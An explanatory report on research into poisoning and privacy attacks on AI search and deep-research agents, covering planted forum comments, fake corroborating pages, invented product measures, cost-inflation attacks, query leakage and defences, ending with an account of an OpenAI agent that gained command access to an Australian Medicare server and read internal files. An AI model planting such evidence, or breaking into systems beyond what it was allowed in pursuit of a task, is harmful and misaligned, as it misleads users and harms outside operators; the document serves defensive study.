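A planted claim has to pass through several stages to mislead a reader. The agent first retrieves the page and may then cite it. Here, the agent "believes" the claim if its report presents it as true. The table shows how far the 13-word text got.

| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the edited page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
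| Report cited the edited page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the detailed results, this range (the last row of the table) is the share of reports that named the product, among runs in which the edited page came up.

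Co-STORM cited the page every time it came up but named the product only about half the time. OmniThink was the most resistant, apparently because it passes on only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing. When the edited page came up, STORM always named an invented roadside assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more cautious about unfamiliar cryptocurrencies.

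A report could mention a product to warn against it, so *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts only answers that present the product favourably.

Liu and colleagues found the same gap between citation and repetition on the live web. In the first week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of their posts, but only 7.5% repeated a detail planted in the posts. Posts about the invented concept did best, since no other pages discussed it, while those on a heavily covered topic did much worse.

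### How a citation lends authority to a planted claim

Suppose a stranger on the heat-pump forum praises a brand that doesn't exist. A human visitor might dismiss the comment after noticing that the account is new and that nobody else has heard of the brand. The agent's report describes the brand in the same measured prose as everything else, with the same kind of reference number as, say, a field trial or a government guide, so the homeowner doesn't see those warning signs.

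Checking the citation may even give readers misplaced confidence in the claim, because the link leads to a real page on a familiar site and the page contains the claim. The citation is accurate, but it doesn't show who wrote the comment or why.

A citation also doesn't mean that anyone has vetted the page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, estimates that AI wrote about one in five of the sources they cited. The estimate relies on a single detection tool, which can be wrong. Some products were also still citing posts by Liu and colleagues four days after the team deleted them.

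### SafeSearch: one bad site among real results

WARP works only if a search returns the edited page. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do once an unreliable site is among their search results. The researchers tested 17 models on 300 cases created with AI, divided equally among misinformation, hidden instructions, advertising, bias and harmful output. In each case, the user asked an innocent question, and the researchers added one AI-written site to five real search results.

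The attack's highest success rate was 90.5%, against GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest set-up, where the model had to answer from a single search. The rate fell to 77.8% when the same model could choose to search up to three times, and to 57.4% in a deep-research set-up. Much of the improvement seems to come from searching more, which gives the model a chance to find sources that disagree. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was misled in only 4.6% of runs when it controlled its own searches.

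These rates do not measure how often agents fail in everyday use, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. The bad site was always present, and the researchers kept only cases that had already misled a small model. The tests also date from late 2025, and newer models may do better. The comparison between types of attack is more informative. In the deep-research set-up, misinformation succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini in 77.2% of runs, while hidden instructions succeeded in only 9.4%.

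Users would have had little reason to complain. When the models controlled their own searches, an AI judge rated the answers slightly more helpful with the bad site than without it (92.2 against 91.4 out of 100). The judge scored how useful an answer appeared, not whether it was true.

Dong and colleagues also describe a real case in which a developer lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key.

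### What filters miss and what blocking removes

A WARP comment contains no instructions, so a filter that checks for instructions won't catch it. Another common filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, because some older attacks used garbled strings of words. Zhang and colleagues found that their planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so this filter would tend to discard genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

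A developer could ask another model to judge each page. In SafeSearch, GPT-4.1-mini caught 44.2% of the bad sites this way and cut the attacks' success by roughly half. Reminding the agent that some sites are unreliable barely helped. GPT-4.1-mini could often recognise a bad site when asked only to do that, but still relied on such sites when answering a question. Dong and colleagues had not tried to make the sites hard to detect, so a careful attacker would probably get more of them past the check.

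Blocking user-generated sites stops WARP on those sites. Zhang and colleagues removed eight of them from Co-STORM's results, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2. An AI judge's score for the reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

The researchers nevertheless conclude that blocking makes reports worse. Their scores only weakly support this, but they argue that the scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and would not capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since the homeowner's forum, for example, has owners' actual heating bills. A list of eight sites also leaves out smaller forums, where moderation may be weaker.

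### The business of being recommended

Sellers have an obvious reason to want what WARP achieved. Generative engine optimisation (GEO), the successor to search engine optimisation, is the practice of writing and placing pages so that AI systems cite or recommend them. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers selling it, with entry prices in the English-speaking market from $29 to $2,500 a month.

Much of the usual advice on getting pages cited by AI systems may not work. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) analysed 158,099 answers to commercial questions. Most of the page features that consultants recommend seemed to help only because they are common on popular websites. Among pages of the same website, they made no clear difference. For ChatGPT, page features explained 2.8% of the variation in citations within websites, while the pages its search retrieved explained 32%. Sellers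 therefore have good reason to put their message on pages that AI systems already retrieve.

In late May 2026, the moderators of a biohacking community on Reddit banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the community to influence AI answers, according to Koebler (2026) in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack with 460 questions adapted from supplement forums. In 46 of its reports, Co-STORM named a compound that does not exist.

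The service is also cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a GEO provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within half an hour, the provider had published 13 posts, and an hour later an AI search product cited one and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

### Where optimisation becomes manipulation

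A heat-pump maker does nothing wrong by publishing accurate running costs in a form that AI systems can easily use. The maker is manipulating those systems if it invents the figures or poses as a satisfied customer. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that demonstrated both tactics by posting fake reviews across the web for a fitness tracker that did not exist. Several chatbots recommended the tracker.

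In May 2026, Google extended the wording of its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine. A BBC investigation had found that misleading pages could influence those responses, according to *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026).

Reddit removed four communities under its rule against content manipulation. Otterly, a company that sells GEO tools, had built them for an experiment, and it admits in *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) that it manufactured the activity in them. With the removal, Otterly lost 474 AI citations that pointed to the communities.

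Otterly had described its method in public. Most manipulation is harder to prove, because a page rarely shows who paid for it. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for near-identical posts on several sites, or for accounts that suddenly change subject, but they did not test how well these signs work. An agent that reads only one comment in one thread would not see either sign.

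## Planted evidence that changes what an agent believes and looks for next

Comparing several sources helps protect an agent against one false comment, but an attacker can plant more than one. Planted pages can also redirect the agent's later searches. In closed test environments in 2026, several teams found that false pages that seemed to agree made agents less suspicious, and that a few pages could lead an agent to research something that didn't exist.

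### The same false claim at three levels

In a September 2026 study, Bi and colleagues invented 154 brands in eight product categories, including sunscreen and power banks. They collected 72,039 real web pages and added 770 false ones promoting the invented brands. Ten models, working as search agents, then answered 120 shopping questions in Chinese, half of which asked for a recommendation and the rest for verification.

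The researchers repeated the test with three versions of the false pages. In the first, the pages only praised the brand, as a personal post might. In the second, the praise appeared in a plausible buying guide or review. In the third, ratings, certificates and test reports on different pages seemed to support one another. The brands, claims and number of false pages stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of presentation.

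Bi and colleagues followed each run step by step, recording whether the agent saw an invented brand, accepted it as a candidate, verified it, corrected itself and resisted recommending it at the end. Verification counted only if the agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not written. Even calling the brand "worth considering" counted as a recommendation. A separate model scored, from 0 to 2, how well each agent recognised that the evidence was unreliable.

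The table shows how often agents that had seen an invented brand recommended it, averaged across the ten models. The cautious instructions told agents to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to check important claims against independent sources.

| Instructions | Level 1: direct praise | Level 2: praise in a guide or review | Level 3: apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43% | 48% | 51% |
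| Cautious | 29% | 36% | 39% |

With standard instructions, the average recognition score fell from 1.02 at the first level to 0.33 at the third. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap". The effect was much larger in some models than in others. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended invented brands in 30% of runs at the first level and 52% at the third, while Kimi K3's rate stayed between 32% and 38% across all levels.

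An AI model may present a claim as a consensus if it is repetitive, neatly formatted and apparently from many sources, and sellers already plant content to exploit this weakness. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at a Chinese research institute, compares the practice to giving the model a doctored reference room. The newspaper found that the trade in planted content continued even after a television investigation in March made more people aware of it.

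### More checking, little correction

Cautious instructions raised the share of runs with proper verification from about 2% to 17%. That share was almost the same at all three levels of elaborateness in the false pages, yet agents recommended invented brands more often when the pages were more elaborate. A drop in checking therefore can't explain the increase.

Bi and colleagues' figures suggest that the main problem is how rarely agents go back to check an invented brand they have accepted, although they conclude that checking rarely leads to correction. With cautious instructions, agents visibly accepted an invented brand and then verified it properly in only 23 runs, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. This interpretation is tentative because 23 runs are very few and GPT-5.6 Sol did not reveal enough of its reasoning to show what it had accepted along the way.

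Caution also increased the amount of text the models processed by about a quarter on average and made their answers slightly less useful. It barely changed the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the two models tested, letting the model reason at length before it acted was more reliable, cutting recommendations of invented brands by 9 to 20 percentage points.

Agents can rely on false evidence that their models would recognise as misleading if asked, as SafeSearch also found. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) used only false documents that five models with web search had all identified as misleading, and gave them to research agents running on three of those models. The agents adopted the false conclusion in an average of 54.7% of their reports after receiving a single document, and in none of them without one.

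Zhu and colleagues also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. The checker searched the same contaminated sources as the first agent, so it could find the false document again and accept it as support.

### How an early page redirects later searches

A false remark on a forum can redirect an agent, as the useful one about radiators did. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT Researcher, a research agent with public code. For each question, the study placed up to five false documents among real search results, where they had to compete for a place.

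One of the 25 questions asked about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents claimed that the mainstream approach had failed and that "sonofusion" had taken over. The agent made sonofusion one of its subtopics and searched for it, which brought up more of the planted documents.

This could have happened simply because the agent read more false text. To test this, Pan and colleagues saved the lists of subtopics the agent drew up after seeing one or five false documents. They then reran the research with each list fixed and either one or five false documents available to the searches. The table shows how much of the resulting reports matched the planted story.

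| Fixed list of subtopics | One false document in the searches | Five false documents in the searches |
|---|---|---|
| From a run with one false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| From a run with five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first list, four extra false documents made no difference, because the agent's searches rarely led to them. The second list increased the damage even when only one false document was available, so most of the harm came through the plan.

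These percentages are shares of the claims in a report, not shares of reports. Pan and colleagues took 30 claims from each report and had a model judge which ones matched the planted story. They gave explanations of causes and general framing more weight than single facts. They chose these weights themselves, but other weightings produced the same pattern.

More rounds of research made the contamination harder to see, though they did not steadily increase it. Reports based on only a few rounds tended to present the planted story openly as a way of looking at the subject. After more rounds, parts of the story appeared as ordinary facts and measurements, which readers have less reason to question.

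A false document can be more dangerous when it appears late in the research. When Zhu and colleagues introduced one at the start, agents adopted its conclusion in 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% when it was introduced just before the agent wrote the report. An early document can steer the research, which a late one cannot, but the agent still has time to find evidence that contradicts it.

### Keeping searches close to the question

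Pan and colleagues propose a defence called root-query anchoring, which reminds the model of the user's original question whenever it extracts findings or plans new searches. On ten questions, this cut the share of infected claims in the reports from 38.5% to 18.3%. Three other defences, including a filter for unusual text and retrieving more documents, left that share between 23.9% and 29.3%.

The reports' quality score also rose from 0.50 to 0.62, which is encouraging, but the score rewards staying on topic, which the reminder tells the agent to do. Anchoring also reduced the infected share on two other research agents, from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica. Results varied widely between questions, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

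Reminding an agent of its question helps most when planted material leads it off topic, and less when the material seems directly relevant, as it did in the next experiment.

### An invented way to compare products

Luo and colleagues asked whether an attacker could change an agent's recommendation by changing the basis of comparison. They created a small offline web covering 20 product categories, with five fictional products in each, all scored on four ordinary criteria. In each category, one product was clearly the best, and the one the attacker wanted to promote came third.

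The researchers tested three models in 3,520 research runs. In each attack, they added three pages to the test web. Some attacks praised the chosen product directly, with or without hidden instructions to the agent. Another made up a measure, such as a stability index for portable power stations, on which the chosen product did well.

Without an attack, the agents always picked the best product. With 18 ordinary pages about each category, the invented measure made the attacker's product the top pick in 16% of reports, compared with 0% for direct praise and 5% for adding hidden instructions. With only six ordinary pages, the invented measure worked in 28% of reports, direct praise in 6%, and adding hidden instructions in 1%.

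Direct praise failed because most other pages contradicted it, but no ordinary page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. More than 95% of the reports included the measure, and the agent searched for it by name in 72% of runs with the larger collection and 88% with the smaller one.

Redirecting the agent's plan seems to have strengthened the attack, but the attack could succeed without it. In a test with two of the models and the larger collection, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2% when the agent was limited to one round of searching, though with so few runs this difference could be due to chance. When ordinary pages were scarce, the agent usually found the pages about the measure in its first round anyway.

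The models differed mainly in how much the measure affected their recommendations. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but made the attacker's product its top pick in only 5% of runs, compared with 35% for Qwen3.8-Flash. A report can repeat an unsupported criterion without basing its conclusion on it, which is another reason to measure conclusions as well as citations.

### Which defences worked

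Luo and colleagues tried four defences against the invented measure. The results below combine Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs behind each figure.

| Defence | Attacker's product chosen under attack | Best product chosen without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Detecting hidden instructions | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discarding searches unlike the original question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Telling the agent to verify claims | 8.8% | 86.2% |
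| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% |

The detector caught every page with hidden instructions, but the pages about the invented measure contained no hidden instructions. Discarding searches that strayed from the question removed 39% of searches for the measure and 9% of ordinary searches, but did not change the share of wrong recommendations. Searches for the measure can seem relevant, since a buyer might reasonably look up a new way to compare power stations.

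Luo and colleagues present this filter as a version of Pan and colleagues' anchoring, but it deletes searches after the model has written them, using a score for similarity in meaning. Pan and colleagues' method shows the model the question again while it plans. The filter failed against this attack, but the experiment didn't directly test Pan and colleagues' anchoring.

Telling the agent to verify claims more than halved the attacker's success, partly because the agent became reluctant to recommend anything. With this instruction, it gave no top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. Under attack, it chose the best product slightly less often than it had without the instruction.

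The researchers propose provenance tagging, which tracks where the idea for a search came from. Suppose only one of the pages an agent has read mentions a certain index, and the agent then searches for that index. Every page it finds this way will probably mention the index, but that doesn't confirm that the index matters. The system labels these pages and instructs the agent not to base its conclusion on them alone.

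Tagging preserved the agent's perfect record when there was no attack and prevented 8 of the 32 wrong recommendations, but it was triggered in only about a fifth of the attacked runs. When two sites mentioned the invented measure, it prevented only 2 of 30 wrong recommendations, because the method counts sites and the same person can own both. Tagging adds little overhead and appears harmless, so it is worth including, but a better version would need evidence that the sources are independent.

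### Running up the user's bill

An attacker who runs up the user's costs does harm even if the agent's report is correct. Security researchers call this "denial of wallet".

Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Fence*, used 91 question-answering tasks to test 14 kinds of attack on eight agent designs, all running the same 2024 model. Attacks that ran up costs had the highest average success rate (62%), followed by those that confused the agent about who had authority over it (54%), poisoned the material it retrieved (47%) and manipulated its plan (44%).

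The exact order is uncertain because the margins of error overlap and some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, it classes all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which it defines as a success rate of at least 30%, but reports an average below 20% for that attack. Costs are clearly a serious risk in these designs, but the evidence that they are the greatest risk is weak.

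Attacks that lead an agent into wasteful research may be among the easier risks to limit. Preventing the agent from automatically retrying failed steps significantly reduced the danger, while looser settings raised the attacks' success rate from 58% to 81%. Luo and colleagues point out that wasteful research is hard to detect because the agent is supposed to look further into a subject. A spending limit works without detection, although it may cut short a useful investigation.

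### What sandbox results say about real products

Few researchers have studied these problems. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of security in research agents and related search systems. Of these, only *Agent-Fence* examined costs, and nine dealt with planning, compared with 19 that dealt with how systems weigh evidence.

None of the 34 studies tested poisoning from end to end on a commercial research product, which would involve publishing a false page, letting the product find it and checking the finished report. WARP ruled out such a test as unethical.

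Zhu and colleagues gave false documents directly to Gemini Deep Research as source files and left its web search switched on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. When the three documents appeared to come from sources with little authority, the rate fell to 8%. A commercial product can therefore accept false evidence even when it is able to check the web. But the agent didn't have to find the documents itself, and it may have good reason to trust a file from its user more than a stranger's web page.

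The same gap affects the invented-measure experiment. The test web was so small that agents read at least one of the attacker's pages in 99% to 100% of runs. On the real web, an agent would first have to find the page. If that happened in one session in a hundred, a 28% success rate would fall to about 0.3% of all sessions. How often agents would find such a page is unknown and probably depends heavily on the topic, as citations did in Liu and colleagues' test on the live web.

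Commercial agents may also judge evidence better than the test agents did. Luo and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, although Bi and colleagues found that such reasoning is a useful protection. The products were also fictional, so the models had no prior knowledge to set against the false pages. This makes the test less representative of famous brands, but not of new companies that nobody has reviewed.

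Sandbox success rates are therefore poor estimates of how often real products fail, but some comparisons between defences should still hold outside the sandbox. The instruction detector, for example, failed for reasons unrelated to the size of the test web. The benefit of anchoring is less certain, because it varied so much between agents and questions. Luo and colleagues suggest that vendors help to test their products on controlled copies of the web. Such tests would include the search step without exposing the public to false pages.

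## MosaicLeaks: search queries that reveal private documents

A research agent that reads a company's documents and then searches the web can reveal what the documents contain through the wording of its queries. This can happen even if nobody has planted a page or hijacked the agent, as Radware did in ShadowLeak. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models research tasks based on company files and public web pages. Depending on the model, an observer who saw only the web queries could learn at least part of a private fact in 10% to 43% of sessions.

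Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), of the South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, write that much of the earlier research on leaks from agents assumed an attacker. They examined 12 everyday tasks in which there was no attacker.

### How harmless queries add up

Suppose a heat-pump maker secretly plans to buy Brackwell, a small compressor manufacturer, for up to €90 million. An employee gives a research agent the board papers and asks it to look for problems. The agent searches for the main suppliers of heat-pump compressors, then for Brackwell's pension obligations, then for the rules on approving a €90 million takeover.

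A customer, a student or a journalist might send any one of these queries. Someone who sees all three within ten minutes can guess that a heat-pump company wants to buy Brackwell, and roughly what it would pay. That person could tip off a rival bidder or buy Brackwell's shares before the price rises.

Gurung and colleagues call this the mosaic effect, an idea long used in disputes over government secrecy. Public documents can produce it too. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) point out in *As We May Search* that a researcher's collection of public papers can reveal a confidential line of research.

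Research agents are prone to leaking private information through searches because they write narrower queries as they learn more. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks ChatGPT about cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send a search provider a general query about such drugs, then one that names a particular compound. Connected sources can shape the queries too. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by Embrace The Red, ChatGPT can use relevant information from connectors when it searches the web.

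### What MosaicLeaks measured

MosaicLeaks contains 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which later ones depend on earlier answers. The agent needs both company files and web pages for 790 of the tasks, and only company files for nearly all the rest. The files belong to three fictional companies, and a fixed collection of pages stands in for the web.

In one example, the agent twice searches the web for the growth in online traffic at Lee's Market, a fictional retailer. These searches are unnecessary, because the answer, 15%, is in the company's own files. The agent's next query is about something else but includes the figure 15%. An observer can infer that this was the answer to the earlier searches, and so learns the retailer's private figure.

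The observer was an AI model that received the web queries in order, but not the files, the agent's reasoning or its answers. Gurung and colleagues measured whether the observer could work out what the agent was researching (intent), answer at least one question about the private files (answers), and state a true private fact without being given a question (claims). The claims test is the strictest. Their main measure, privacy leakage, counts sessions in which the observer got an answer or a claim at least partly right.

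| Model | Tasks solved | Privacy leakage | Intent | Answers | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 9.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% |

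These rates don't show how often agents leak in everyday work. When building the tasks, the researchers had a model write trial searches for questions that linked two documents, and dropped a question if none of the searches contained the linking detail. This selection made leaks more likely, although an agent can solve the tasks without leaking. The observer also saw every query from one task with no other traffic mixed in, which Gurung and colleagues describe as a stress test. All six models are open and ran in the researchers' own agent, so how much commercial products leak remains unknown.

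### Does a better agent leak more?

Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by rewarding it for finding and choosing the right documents. This raised the share of tasks it solved from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised its privacy leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%. The model learned to search more, sending an average of 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8. Training two other small models the same way also increased both success and leakage.

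Luo and colleagues conclude from this that agents with better task performance tend to leak more. That holds for training that rewards only success, but the table doesn't support it as a general rule, because Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most tasks and leaked the least.

Telling the agent not to reveal private information cut Gemma4-31B-IT's leakage from 9.7% to 1.9% but made no difference to StepFun-3.5-Flash's. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's leakage fell to 25.5%, apparently because the model searched the web less, and the share of tasks it solved fell by about four percentage points.

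### Training an agent to leak less

The researchers then added a penalty for leaking to the training. A small classifier estimates the probability *P* that a set of queries reveals something private. Each time the agent sends a batch of queries, the training program calculates two costs:

- direct cost = max(0, *P*(batch) − 0.5)
- mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(earlier queries and batch) − max(*P*(earlier queries), 0.5))

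The penalty is the larger of the two costs. Suppose a batch scores 0.4 by itself, the earlier queries score 0.55, and all of them together score 0.9. The direct cost is zero because the batch looks harmless, but the mosaic cost is 0.35, so the agent's reward drops by 0.35.

With this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 58.1% of the tasks and leaked in 6.5%. It still searched the web more than the untrained model, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. Training with only the direct penalty resulted in 15.1% leakage, so counting what queries reveal together helped.

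After this training, the agent's success rate was only 1.2 percentage points lower than after training for success alone, though it searched the company's files more often. The larger burden was preparing the classifier, which required 26,734 examples labelled by another model. A vendor could do that, but most customers can't retrain the agent they use. The researchers tested the method only on models with up to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

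StepFun-3.5-Flash both labelled the training examples and served as the main observer and judge, which could make the results look better than they were. Gurung and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. In this evaluation, 52.0% of sessions leaked private information before training, 75.7% after training for success alone, and 14.3% after privacy training.

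Opus also judged that it had worked out the privacy-trained agent's research intent in about three-quarters of sessions, while StepFun-3.5-Flash judged that it had done so in 19% on the same tasks. Opus may have guessed better or scored more generously, and nobody checked the scores against human judgement. The gap matters a great deal to the heat-pump maker, whose secret is what it is researching, because an agent can reveal the takeover while keeping every figure in the board papers private.

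### What network traffic alone reveals

Some observers can learn private information without seeing the text of the queries. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, a 2025 study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested what an observer could infer from the sites an agent contacts and the timing and volume of its traffic. The agents visited between 70 and 140 sites for a single request, which leaves a far more distinctive trail than a person's occasional browsing.

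The attack applies to agents that run on the user's own computer or network, a setup some people choose for privacy. It also assumes that the user doesn't hide any traffic from the network operator with tools such as a virtual private network (VPN) or encrypted look-ups of site names.

In the main test of 20 requests, a model scored how closely each guess matched the real request, from 0 to 1. The guesses averaged 0.77 for the goal of the request, 0.74 for the kind of information sought and 0.52 for the specific subject. Jeong and colleagues summarise this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the requests, but that figure is not the share of requests the observer recovered. Scores were lower for two other agents and for one of the other sets of requests. A middling score requires little information, since even a guess based on 2% of the sites scored 0.35 for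 the goal.

The researchers also simulated a week of research by 35 invented people, each with 32 known traits. The observer inferred up to 19 of a person's traits with a score above 0.7, and 12 to 14 in most cases. It scored 0.98 on health insurance, 0.90 on military veteran status and 0.88 on employment status. These figures probably overstate the danger, because a model had written the requests to reflect five of each person's traits, and an observer who always guessed the most common answer would do well on traits such as veteran status.

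When an agent runs on its vendor's servers, the user's internet provider can't see which sites it visits, but the encrypted connection to the vendor can still reveal what a conversation is about. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) used traffic patterns to identify chatbot conversations on sensitive topics such as money laundering. For many models, the method raised no false alarms but found only 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations. None of three countermeasures gave complete protection.

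### Who can see the queries

| Observer | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | The request, any files the agent reads on the vendor's servers, and its queries |
| A search provider | The text of the queries it receives |
| The supplier of a connected tool | Whatever the agent sends to that tool |
| A website | The agent's visits to its own pages |
| An internet provider, employer or VPN operator | The sites contacted, with timing and volume, if the agent runs on the user's side |

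A browser extension or a company's own logging system could also record queries. Websites may be able to tell which product is visiting, because agents work at different speeds. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six agents and found that Claude sent requests quickly and steadily, while ChatGPT paused for long and irregular periods.

The search provider is the most important outside observer for the heat-pump maker because it receives the text of the queries. OpenAI says it may send business and university customers' queries to Microsoft's Bing, without the user's account, device or session identifiers or IP address. Microsoft handles those queries under its own privacy policy. For ChatGPT search in general, OpenAI may pass on the user's approximate location and may use saved memories when it rewrites a query.

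Removing the identifiers protects against the mosaic effect. If Bing receives the three queries about the takeover mixed in with those of many other customers, it has no session number to connect them. Gurung and colleagues did not test an observer in this position. However, a rare name such as Brackwell could still connect the queries, and the query about Brackwell's pensions reveals some interest in the firm even on its own.

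A contract can also forbid a supplier from keeping the queries or using them for other purposes, and give the customer a legal claim if the supplier breaks those rules. But the supplier can still read the queries, the contract doesn't bind the websites and network operators that also handle them, and it can't prevent accidents. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT leaked private chats into Google Search (again)*, a routing fault that OpenAI has since fixed sent chats to Google without users doing anything to share them.

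### Searching locally and masking names

A company can do the work that involves private documents on its own machines. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a search system on an ordinary laptop and scored how well it ranked the right documents, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 on a collection of 100,000 documents and 0.74 on a million. The files for a takeover would easily fit in such a system.

But a laptop can't index the open web, and the leaks in MosaicLeaks came from web queries, not from searches of the company's files. Local search would help more if the company first downloaded a large public collection, such as a register of company accounts, and searched it privately. The download would reveal an interest in company accounts but not in Brackwell. The downloaded copy would also go out of date.

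Software can remove revealing details from an agent's queries before they are sent. When Gurung and colleagues deleted names and figures that the agent had seen in company files, leakage from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without further training, fell from 34.0% to 11.6% without lowering its task success rate. Deleting every name and figure cut leakage to 3.8%, but the agent solved only 42.5% of the tasks. Combining the milder filter with privacy training cut leakage to 2.0%, and the agent solved 57.5%. The milder filter seems a sensible default because it needs no training and adds almost no overhead.

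Zerhoudi and colleagues had worse results with masking. In 285 sensitive legal and medical queries, 61% of the names and similar details were still recoverable, and search quality fell by 24%. They counted recoverable details, whereas Gurung and colleagues counted sessions in which the observer learned a private fact, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Neither method helps when the name is the subject of the search, since an agent can't, for example, look up Brackwell's pension obligations without mentioning Brackwell.

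Zerhoudi and colleagues prefer to send the search service an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the query's meaning, instead of the query's words. In their test, none of the 708 sensitive details could be reconstructed from the embeddings, and search quality barely changed. But the service has to accept embeddings, and its operator would still know which documents it had returned. The researchers acknowledge that sending embeddings carries risks.

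### Hiding real research among decoys

An agent can also research invented questions, or decoys, alongside the real one. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, five decoys lowered the network observer's score for the goal of the request from 0.77 to 0.57. They protected personal traits less well. The median score fell by 24% for work-related traits and 8% for demographic traits, and did not fall for behavioural traits. Each decoy adds the cost of another research session.

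The heat-pump maker's agent could research five other compressor firms as thoroughly as it researches Brackwell. A search provider would then struggle to identify the target, but would still learn that someone was thinking of buying a compressor firm.

When Jeong and colleagues limited an agent to a tenth of its usual sites, the observer's score for the goal fell to 0.61, and an AI judge rated the reports as useful as before. The judge did not assess how well the reports would withstand planted evidence. In SafeSearch, agents that searched more were harder to mislead, so an agent that reads less to protect its user's privacy may be easier to deceive.

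A VPN hides the sites an agent visits from the internet provider but not from the VPN operator, and the search provider still receives the text of each query. Jeong and colleagues nevertheless consider network-level protection, such as VPNs and anonymity systems, the only robust safeguard against the attack they studied.

Some designs that protect against hidden instructions give the web-searching agent no access to private files. This would keep the price limit and the rest of the board papers out of its queries, but the employee would still have to tell it to research Brackwell.

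## The Medicare portal breach: a research agent that took data it was not allowed to see

In MosaicLeaks, agents revealed their users' secrets without being attacked. Agents can also harm outsiders this way. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on an ordinary research question broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. There is no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

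### A question about skin medicines

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. To train and test such models, OpenAI gives them research questions like those a user might ask. It asked this model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

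The agent first tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government agency that publishes health statistics, but failed to reach non-public data there. It then turned to the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anyone can download reports from the portal without an account, but the agent found a way to run commands on the server behind it. It used this access to look through source code and technical information. OpenAI says the agent was still trying to find the figures on skin medicines.

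Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Services Australia, which runs the portal, might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's help, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

### How the news reached the government

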